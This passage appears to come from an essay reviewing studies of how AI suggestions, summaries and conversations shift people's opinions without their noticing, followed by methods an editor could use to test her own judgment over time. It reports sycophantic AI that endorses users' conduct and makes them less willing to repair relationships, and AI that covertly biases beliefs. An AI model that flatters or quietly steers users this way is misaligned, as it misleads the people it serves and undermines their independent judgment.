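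Scientific American reports that participants tended not to think the suggestions were biased or to notice that their own views had changed. An average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved half a point, or that half of them moved one point and the rest did not move. Some of those who noticed no change may therefore have been right. Participants' opinions are also weak evidence that the suggestions were balanced, because they judged the suggestions after their attitudes had moved, and a one-sided argument looks more balanced to someone who already agrees with it.

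The suggestions influenced people more as autocomplete than as static text, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* Exposure to the AI's arguments therefore cannot be the whole explanation. People may treat a sentence that appears while they are writing as partly their own thought, much as the Swedish voters came to defend answers that someone else had filled in for them.

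### What people think moved them

Researchers can test awareness more directly when they know how much each person's opinion changed. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 American adults imagined buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. They rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or a set of actual reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by changing words such as "easy" and "difficult". They measured each source's influence by how much a person's rating changed immediately after that source.

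On average, the AI summaries moved people's opinion of a product by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. People then ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful each had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary had moved them more than the reviews had in about 27% to 28%. In about two-thirds of cases, people gave the higher rank to whichever of the two had moved them more. In most of the other cases, they gave the reviews too much credit.

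This result could reflect unrecognised influence, but there is another possible explanation. Suppose a woman reads a negative summary of a camera and lowers her rating from 4 to 2. She then reads four angry reviews and leaves it at 2. Only the summary changed her rating, but she could truthfully say that the reviews helped her more, because they showed her that the summary was right. Wang and colleagues asked about helpfulness, not influence, and had not planned this analysis in advance. Their result shows that what people say helped them is an unreliable guide to what changed their opinions. It is less clear that people would have been wrong if asked what changed their opinions.

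*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) did ask people about influence, and their answers were more accurate. The researchers had 240 American investors rank three anonymous pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI system, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance. All three companies were reasonable choices, so no ranking was correct. For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and to personal circumstances such as their job, income and stage of life, which the researchers call context-based personalization.

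| | Without context-based personalization | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People who changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| How far the advice seemed tailored to them (1 to 7) | 3.39 | 5.57 |
| How right they thought the AI's ranking was (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| How much they felt the AI had influenced them (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Personalization changed many more decisions, but it had no detectable effect on seven ratings of the AI, which covered its correctness, intelligence, likeability, quality and trustworthiness, and whether people would use it again. Someone who checked for influence by asking herself whether she had started to trust the AI more would have missed it. But the last row of the table shows that people can notice what AI does to their opinions. Those who received the more persuasive version correctly felt more influenced. Investors with less expertise also felt more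 influenced than those with more, and they seem to have moved further, though the difference in movement was not statistically reliable.

These investors may have been more aware than the people writing essays because they had ranked the companies only minutes earlier and could see their ranking beside the AI's during the conversation. The AI also argued openly for its own ranking, whereas the essay writers were using what looked like a typing aid.

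Rahman and colleagues conclude that recognising influence is not the same as resisting it. They may be right, but they asked about influence only after people had made their final ranking, when it was too late for recognition to affect it. They also found that people who began furthest from the AI's ranking moved furthest towards it, but judged it less correct. Both can be true because a person who moves halfway towards an opinion still disagrees with it.

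Some changes in opinion are hard to notice because the person would still give the same answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated how strongly they believed a claim from 0% to 100%, read an AI response, and then rated their belief again. The researchers distinguished a belief switch, which crosses the middle of the scale, from a belief shift, which is any movement towards or away from the AI's position. Someone who goes from 60% to 85% has shifted by 25 points without switching, and could reasonably say that the AI hadn't changed their mind.

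Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also shifted beliefs but caused fewer switches, so people who watch for AI that sounds too sure of itself may miss the responses most likely to change their mind. Participants moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, in many cases because they had misunderstood which side it was on.

### Biased and flattering AI

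People can also pick up a bias from AI without seeing an argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 120 people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage were moving right. After practising alone, each person worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, another overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and the third made large random errors. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not copy it.

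Working with the biased algorithm raised people's own estimates by about two points compared with their practice session. In a follow-up, 50 people used only that algorithm, and their estimates became more biased the longer they worked with it. Working with the accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large by the researchers' measures.

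If people generally notice good influences more than bad ones, they will think better of their AI use than they should. The evidence that they do is only suggestive. Glickman and Sharot had to put a rise in bias and a fall in error on a common scale to call the effects equal. Participants also decided on every trial how much weight to give the algorithm in a joint answer, so when asked about influence, some may have reported how much they had chosen to rely on each algorithm.

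People have a reason to welcome bias that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with 1,605 people who imagined themselves in someone else's conflict.

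Participants often described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and they trusted it more than the critical one. They had asked it for an outside opinion and thought they had received one. Those who saw the AI as more objective were also more affected by the flattery.

But the experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The one-point gap could therefore come partly from critical AI making people doubt themselves. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been in the right, so some people may have had good reason to become surer of themselves.

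### Do warnings help?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". A warning afterwards might fail because a person who remembers having always held her new opinion sees nothing to correct.

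Telling people they are dealing with AI does not seem to help either. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from AI. Those who were told it came from AI trusted it less, but it changed their judgment just as much. Rahman and colleagues cite similar results for labels on AI-written policy messages and on personalized messages.

Other warnings have worked. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones, with help from an AI system that made systematic errors. In an earlier series, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, the same researchers had found that people kept making such errors after the AI was gone. This time, people who read that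 the AI was wrong 20% of the time picked up less of its bias than people who read that it was right 80% of the time. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. In a third, it gave some protection, but people who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

Perhaps the warning helped because participants could check the AI's advice against the cells in front of them. Someone writing about the death penalty has no such check, so after a warning she may try to be careful but still not know which of her thoughts to distrust.

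A warning can also make AI less persuasive by telling people that it is biased against their political side. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view that most economists hold. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party's sources, and ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as biased against their side. But ChatGPT was defending the expert consensus, so the warning may have kept some people from correcting a mistaken view. A warning that makes people resist AI in general will lead them to reject good advice too.

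### Influence on which questions seem important

AI feedback could lead people to work on different questions even if they reject every suggestion. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes a neuroscientist who gets AI feedback on her grant proposals and isn't worried, because her mind is active and she doesn't feel bound by the comments. Many people who work with AI would likewise say that they are safe because they decide on each suggestion themselves. Requarth accepts that an expert can recognise a bad suggestion, but once the AI has pointed to a problem, the expert is thinking about it, whether or not she likes the proposed solution.

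Suppose an AI flags 20 sentences in a chapter as unclear, and the editor disagrees about all of them. A log of her decisions would show that she rejected every flag. But she has spent the morning thinking about clarity, and may not have asked whether the chapter is fair to the people it criticises. If this happens every week, she may come to think of editing as mainly a matter of clarity. Reviewing her decisions would not reveal this change, because none of them was a mistake.

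Requarth's point is an argument, not an experimental result, but some of the experiments support it. In the investment study, the AI had the same facts and defended its assigned ranking whether or not it personalized its arguments. Personalizing them changed only the emphasis and framing, yet many more people changed their rankings. Wang and colleagues found that AI summaries had much more influence when people read them before the reviews rather than after, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. A summary at the top of a page can apparently affect how people interpret the rest.

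People can also absorb a view from AI output that makes no explicit suggestion. Glickman and Sharot showed people images of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, in which 85% of the managers were white men. Afterwards, participants picked a white man more often when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such change.

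Expertise may not help people notice. Requarth describes an experiment without AI in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted the prices had influenced them, but the agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgment.

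### Is AI different from other influences?

The best reply to all this is that people have always absorbed opinions without noticing, as the estate agents also illustrate. Few could say which book or teacher first made them care about a plain style. Most of the high-school students who changed their minds about busing after listening to another student did not notice either. Search engines determine what people read first, and psychologists have tested warnings about biased search results too. If unnoticed influence were enough to discredit an opinion, people would have to give up most of what they believe.

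Unnoticed influence can also improve people's opinions. People learned from the accurate algorithm to judge the dots better, without copying its answers. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction with generative artificial intelligence*, AI recommendations could strengthen or reverse people's gender stereotypes, depending on which way the recommendations leaned.

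This reply is right that learning that AI shaped an opinion doesn't show that the opinion is wrong. But AI could still differ from a colleague. Glickman and Sharot compared the two in a task where people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were more sad. After giving their own answer, participants saw another one, and the researchers varied both its source and what they told participants about it.

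| Source of the other answers | What participants believed | Rise in participants' own "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 0.9 points (not statistically significant) |

Both the AI's answers and its reputation contributed. The researchers had trained it on the judgments of people who answered "more sad" 53% of the time, but it gave that answer 65% of the time. It was also more consistent than people are, which makes a bias easier to learn.

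Consistency matters outside the laboratory too. If the editor listens to nine colleagues whose biases are independent and typically about 6 points, the bias in their average opinion will be about 2 points, because averaging independent errors divides the typical error by the square root of their number. If she instead consults one AI system with a 6-point bias nine times, the average will still be off by 6 points. AI may also agree with her more often than her colleagues do. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other people did.

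But a single AI system may be less biased than the nine colleagues, who could easily share a prejudice of their profession. An editor who works alone, or whose colleagues all trained at the same publisher, might get a wider range of opinions by using AI.

### Minutes and years

Nearly all these experiments lasted minutes. The investors talked to the AI for no more than ten minutes and ranked the companies again immediately. In the face experiment, people who knew they were working with AI answered "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. Nobody knows whether the bias would have kept growing, levelled off or faded over weeks. Rahman and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure could even teach people to recognise personalized arguments and resist them.

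The closest evidence from working life is a case study, described by Vicente and Matute, in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The researchers who reported it believed the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them without meaning to. Much the same might happen to the editor, but a case study cannot rule out other reasons for the change, and the new criteria may have been better.

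Most of the experiments also measured opinions on a particular question, such as whether social media is good for society, which researchers can ask people twice. The editor is worried about her standards, which affect every page she reads. She might give the same opinions on every topic in a survey and still have become more tolerant of a certain kind of argument. The experiments with dots and faces come closer to measuring this because they found changes in how people judged new cases, but estimating the movement of dots is very different from judging a chapter.

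Requarth most wants to see a study that follows scientists who use AI in their own field and looks for changes they have not noticed. He says no such study exists yet. A similar study of editors would need a comparison group willing to work without AI for years, and METR's experience with developers suggests such a group would be hard to recruit.

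## How can a person test whether their judgment has changed?

The editor can test herself without waiting for a study of editors. Several things could mislead her. Her memory of her old opinions may have shifted, an 8 out of 10 may mean something different to her now, her use of AI may be hiding a loss of skill, and she may no longer see faults that she once saw. Different problems call for different tests, and most tests work better if she starts them before the change she wants to detect.

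### Keeping dated records

A dated record can protect a person against misremembering what they used to think. An editor, for example, could choose 20 passages that raise questions she often faces, such as whether a digression should stay, and write down her decision, her confidence and her reasons. A year later, she should decide again before she looks at the old answers. If she read them first, she might defend them, as Swedish voters in one study defended answers that were not their own.

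Her reasons may reveal a change that her decisions do not. For example, she may still cut the same digressions but no longer be able to say much about why. Researchers have begun to score such reasons. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) describes a method that combines 60 scores for people's explanations of their forecasts into one measure of quality, then checks that measure against the forecasts' accuracy.

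### Fixing the meaning of a rating

If the record includes self-ratings, she also needs a way to keep the scale constant. The then-test relies on memory for this, while anchoring vignettes use fixed examples that people rate on the same scale as themselves. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election, yet Mexican respondents reported having less say than Chinese respondents.

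Each participant also rated five invented people who lacked clean drinking water. The least powerful of the five could not vote and suffered in silence, but 40% of the Chinese participants rated themselves lower than this person. The order of the two countries reversed when the researchers compared participants' ratings of themselves with their ratings of the five examples.

The editor could use three edited pages in the same way.

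| What she rates | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Poor page | 3 | 5 |
| Competent page | 6 | 8 |
| Excellent page | 9 | 9 |
| Her own editing | 7 | 7 |
| **Her position** | **Between competent and excellent** | **Between poor and competent** |

She still rates herself 7, but she now rates the sample pages more generously and places herself below the competent one.

This works only if she judges herself by the same standard as the pages and understands the pages the same way each time. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping anchor?*, tested similar assumptions with older people in England who rated their own cognitive and physical functioning. The data contradicted both assumptions, although the cognition ratings passed a less demanding test of the first.

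People's ratings of fixed examples also vary a good deal over time. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, had 100 patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis rate 16 descriptions of invented patients. Three to six months later, 93 of them rated the descriptions again. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was never higher than 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and most of the changes had no consistent direction. The editor should therefore use many sample pages and give little weight to a change in her rating of any one. An outside measurement, such as a count of missed errors, is better still. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, gives medical tests and public records as examples of such measurements.

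### Repeating a test without AI

Regular tests without AI can reveal a gain or loss of skill that AI would otherwise hide. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Among those who used AI, scores were on average 0.22 higher on the study's scale in the middle phase than in the final one. Some people's reports of their AI use also didn't match the logs, so the editor should switch the AI off for her test rather than rely on remembering whether she used it.

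A colleague could plant 200 errors in a set of chapters and count how many the person being tested catches. If that person caught 70% one year and 60% of the errors in a similar set the next, the drop would be about two standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance in a result, and two is a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

Taking a test can improve later scores, which psychologists call a practice effect. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, report average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people repeat an identical test, and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take a different version. If the new version differs only superficially, the gain is often almost as large as with an identical test. The effect weakens with time but can still be noticeable after several years. On a test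 with a standard deviation of 10 points, a practice gain of 2.2 points would hide a loss of the same size.

According to *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, scores on many ability tests rise until about the third attempt and then level off. The editor could therefore take three versions of her test at the start and treat the last score as her baseline. Using versions that differ substantially may also reduce the effect of practice. *Auto-Global Examination of Mental State (Auto-GEMS)* reports that the average score of 73 people who repeated an online cognitive test within four weeks rose from 78.5 to 80.7. The researchers found no practice effect among people who took a parallel version the second time, but that group had only 39 people.

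*Practice-Oriented Retest Learning as the Basic Form of Cognitive Plasticity* points out that, over many years, ageing may lower a person's scores while practice raises them. She could allow for both by having colleagues of a similar age take the same tests on the same dates. If she lost six points and they lost four on average, only two points would need another explanation. However, if her colleagues had also started using AI, this comparison could hide an effect they all shared.

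### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts test her judgment against events, so a change in her standards cannot affect the answers. She might estimate the chance that each new book will sell 5,000 copies in its first year. The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Each forecast is a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the squared difference between the two, so lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives three books chances of 80%, 60% and 90% of selling 5,000 copies, and only the second falls short. Their scores are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, which average about 0.14. A person who always says 50% will score 0.25.

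A forecaster gets her best expected Brier score by stating the probability she actually believes. If a book really has a 70% chance of succeeding, a forecast of 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% gives a worse score of 0.30. She can also use the score to help see what has gone wrong. If she gives 70% to a group of books and only half succeed, this mismatch adds (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 to her average score for that group.

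A change in accuracy takes a lot of forecasts to detect. Suppose her average score worsens from 0.18 to 0.21, and her scores for single forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25. With 100 independent forecasts in each period, the standard error of the difference is

0.25 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.035

The worsening of 0.03 is less than one standard error, so it could easily be luck. She would need about 556 forecasts in each period for a difference of that size to equal two standard errors, and even then she would have only about a 50% chance of seeing a difference that large.

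She needs fewer questions if she pairs each one with an equivalent question from the earlier period, such as one about a similar book by an equally well-known author. Her scores vary partly because some questions are harder than others, and comparing pairs removes much of that variation. If *r* is the correlation between her scores on paired questions, the number she needs falls to 556 × (1 − *r*).

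| Correlation between paired questions | Questions needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 0 | 556 |
| 0.3 | 389 |
| 0.6 | 222 |
| 0.8 | 111 |

The correlation will probably be low for book sales, because luck affects each book separately, even when two books are very similar. It could be much higher for questions with fixed answers, such as whether a sentence contains a mistake.

She could also compare herself with someone who forecasts the same events, since luck then affects both of them. MacKay (2025) shows in *Who has the best probabilities?* that the difference between two forecasters' average scores has a standard deviation of less than δ/√*N*, where *N* is the number of questions and δ is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between their forecasts. If she and a colleague typically differ by 15 percentage points and answer 200 questions in each period, a change of 0.03 in the gap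 between their average scores would be at least two standard errors. She would still have to assume that the colleague's judgment had not changed.

Her scores may also change because the questions have changed. If half of her publisher's books succeeded last year and one in ten succeeds this year, someone who always forecast the overall success rate would improve their score from 0.25 to 0.09 without becoming more skilled. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that forecasts also become easier as the event approaches, so she should always make hers at the same stage. People who choose their own questions can improve their scores by choosing easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) deals with this by comparing each person's score with the scores of others who answered the same question.

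### Comparing old and new work blind

A blind comparison replaces the editor's standard, which may have changed, with someone else's. A colleague picks 20 pairs of passages that the editor edited without AI, each pair with one from last year and one from this year. The colleague matches the passages in each pair for difficulty, removes dates and other clues, and puts each pair in random order. An outside judge then decides which passage in each pair is better edited.

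Suppose he prefers the older passage in 15 of the 20 pairs. If there were really no difference, each choice would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be

2 × (15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.04

The brackets contain the number of ways to choose 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 pairs out of 20. A result like this would be fairly good evidence of a difference. With 14 pairs instead of 15, the probability would be about 0.12.

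Twenty pairs are too few to detect a small change. If the judge prefers her older work 60% of the time in the long run, he will choose it in 15 or more of the 20 pairs in only about one test in eight. A result near 10 out of 20 is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

The judge could also share her bias. If he uses the same AI system, he may have come to like the same kind of prose and so prefer her newer work. She should look for judges who don't use that system, or at least choose several with different habits. Even a clear result shows only that her editing has changed in a way these judges care about. She may have good reason to disagree with them about whether it is worse.

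The manuscripts she edits may be harder than last year's, which would make the newer passages look worse. To avoid this, if she has forgotten most of the changes she made to one of last year's manuscripts, she could edit a clean copy of it again and have the judge compare the two versions.

### Asking people who know her

Other people can see behaviour that a person does not notice in themselves. To find out which traits others judge better, the psychologist Simine Vazire asked 165 people to rate themselves, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them (*Who Knows What About a Person?*, 2010). She also measured how the participants behaved or performed in a laboratory. To measure anxiety, for example, she had them give a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies while a stern experimenter watched, and observers later counted signs of nervousness.

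In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire explains that people judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. Friends judged intelligence and creativity more accurately, and neither was better at judging assertiveness or talkativeness. Vazire suggests that people know their own feelings best but find it hard to be objective about highly desirable qualities. Friends' ratings were even more flattering than the self-ratings, but the people they rated highest tended to score highest on the tests, so their ratings were better for comparing people.

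A later study, *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018), found a different pattern for creativity. It tested 448 school pupils, and two classmates rated each pupil. Both the pupils and their classmates could judge the pupils' creativity and numerical ability to some extent. Verbal intelligence is probably the closest of these abilities to editing. Among 14-year-olds, only classmates judged it accurately, while 18-year-olds had some insight into their own. *Believing in one's abilities*, which summarizes this study and later ones, reports that other people often judge a person's verbal intelligence better than that person does.

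These studies show who can tell clever people from less clever ones, but they don't show who notices when one person changes. The finding that spouses' ratings predicted memory decline is more relevant. But a colleague can misremember the past as easily as a patient's relatives can, so the editor should ask for ratings once now and once in a year, rather than ask only at the end whether she seems different. Specific questions, such as how many of her mistakes the colleague corrected last month, make it harder to give a merely polite answer. She could also record how she works and review the recording, much as one patient recognized her paralysis on video.

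### Assigning periods with and without AI at random

The editor could find a real change by any of these methods and still not know whether AI caused it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that the doctors who looked for adenomas found them in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards, but this drop doesn't establish that AI caused it either. Random assignment deals with this problem because a coin toss has no connection with the editor's mood, workload or health.

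In 2025, the software developer Mike Judge tested whether AI made him faster. For six weeks, he tossed a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, and recorded how long the task took. jmason.ie's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) quotes his results. AI seemed to slow him down by a median of 21%, but the difference was not statistically significant. He calculated that he would need another four months of data to know whether AI was making him faster or slower. But he was confident that it was not doubling his speed, so even this small experiment ruled out the largest claimed speedups for his own work at the time.

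Judge was measuring the immediate effect of AI on his speed. If the editor wants to know whether using AI changes her own skill, she needs longer periods, with an unassisted test at the end of each. Suppose she randomly chooses three of the next six months for working with AI, which she can do in 20 ways. Even if her scores were worse after all three AI months than after the other three, the probability of a split that clean happening by luck, in either direction, would be 2 in 20, or 0.1. With four AI months out of eight, there are 70 ways, and the probability falls to about 0.03. She would therefore need at least eight months, and she could still miss an effect that took years to develop or carried over from one month to the next.

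The editor may also be tempted to save difficult manuscripts for the months when she uses AI, much as METR's developers held back tasks. METR is considering alternatives, including shorter, more intensive experiments and giving everyone fixed tasks. The editor could likewise set aside a few manuscripts for her tests at the start.

### Deciding in advance

If the editor's judgment has worsened, she may use that worse judgment to choose a test or explain away the result. Someone who has stopped caring about factual errors might decide that a test of fact-checking is pointless. She might also repeat a test until she passes. In the earlier example of a mediocre outside test, 40% of impaired people passed. If they could count the best of three independent attempts, about 78% would pass. Picking out one bad result from several tests can also create false alarms. If nothing has changed, and each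 of five independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a decline, the chance that at least one will do so is about 23%.

She can avoid much of this by writing down the test, the date, the judges and the threshold beforehand, and giving a copy to a colleague. MacKay describes how he took advantage of the lack of such a rule in his mathematics department's football forecasting tournament. With a few games left, he replaced his calculated forecasts with more cautious ones to protect his lead. He recommends that everyone submit all their forecasts in advance.

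She should also decide how she will respond to the result, because she may not find it convincing. Vazire reports that small amounts of feedback barely change how people see themselves. The editor could promise that if the blind judge prefers her older work in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, a second editor will check her manuscripts for three months and she will edit without AI one day a week. She can keep this promise even if she thinks the judge is wrong. She may need someone to hold her to it, because small rewards might not be enough. Maier and colleagues gave some people more points for solving practice problems with less help from AI, and found no evidence that this changed how often they asked for complete answers.

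She could have chosen a bad test or threshold, so committing to a second opinion or a few months of working differently is safer than committing to a permanent change. She could also let a colleague who has not seen her results decide whether there is a good reason to alter the plan. She should plan for improvement too, and might decide to keep working as she does now if the judge prefers her newer work in 15 pairs.

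### Starting without a baseline

Someone who never planned to test her judgment may still have a baseline. The editor has old manuscripts, and other people might have exam results, letters or work reports. She can use this material in a blind comparison as long as she did the original work without AI and someone else selects the samples.

If no suitable record exists, she can still measure her current ability. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that accounts for 75% of the variation in how accurately people forecast a wide range of events. She could use it to compare herself with other people, but she couldn't tell from a low score whether she used to be better. Individual results can also mislead, since a third of the people already known to be exceptional forecasters scored at or below the 75th percentile.

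Practical decisions often depend on present ability. If someone misses too many errors to check a medical textbook safely, they need help with it whether they have declined or were never good at it. They can also find out whether their confidence matches their accuracy now, and which kinds of mistake they make most often.

She could look for a recent effect of AI by working without it for a few months and testing herself at the start and end. If her unassisted score rose by more than practice would explain, AI might have been weakening her skill. But she might also have improved because she was editing more carefully or because her work had become easier. A flat score would not rule out harm from AI, because a lasting loss of skill would look the same as no loss. In both cases, she would have a dated test result to use as a baseline for later tests.
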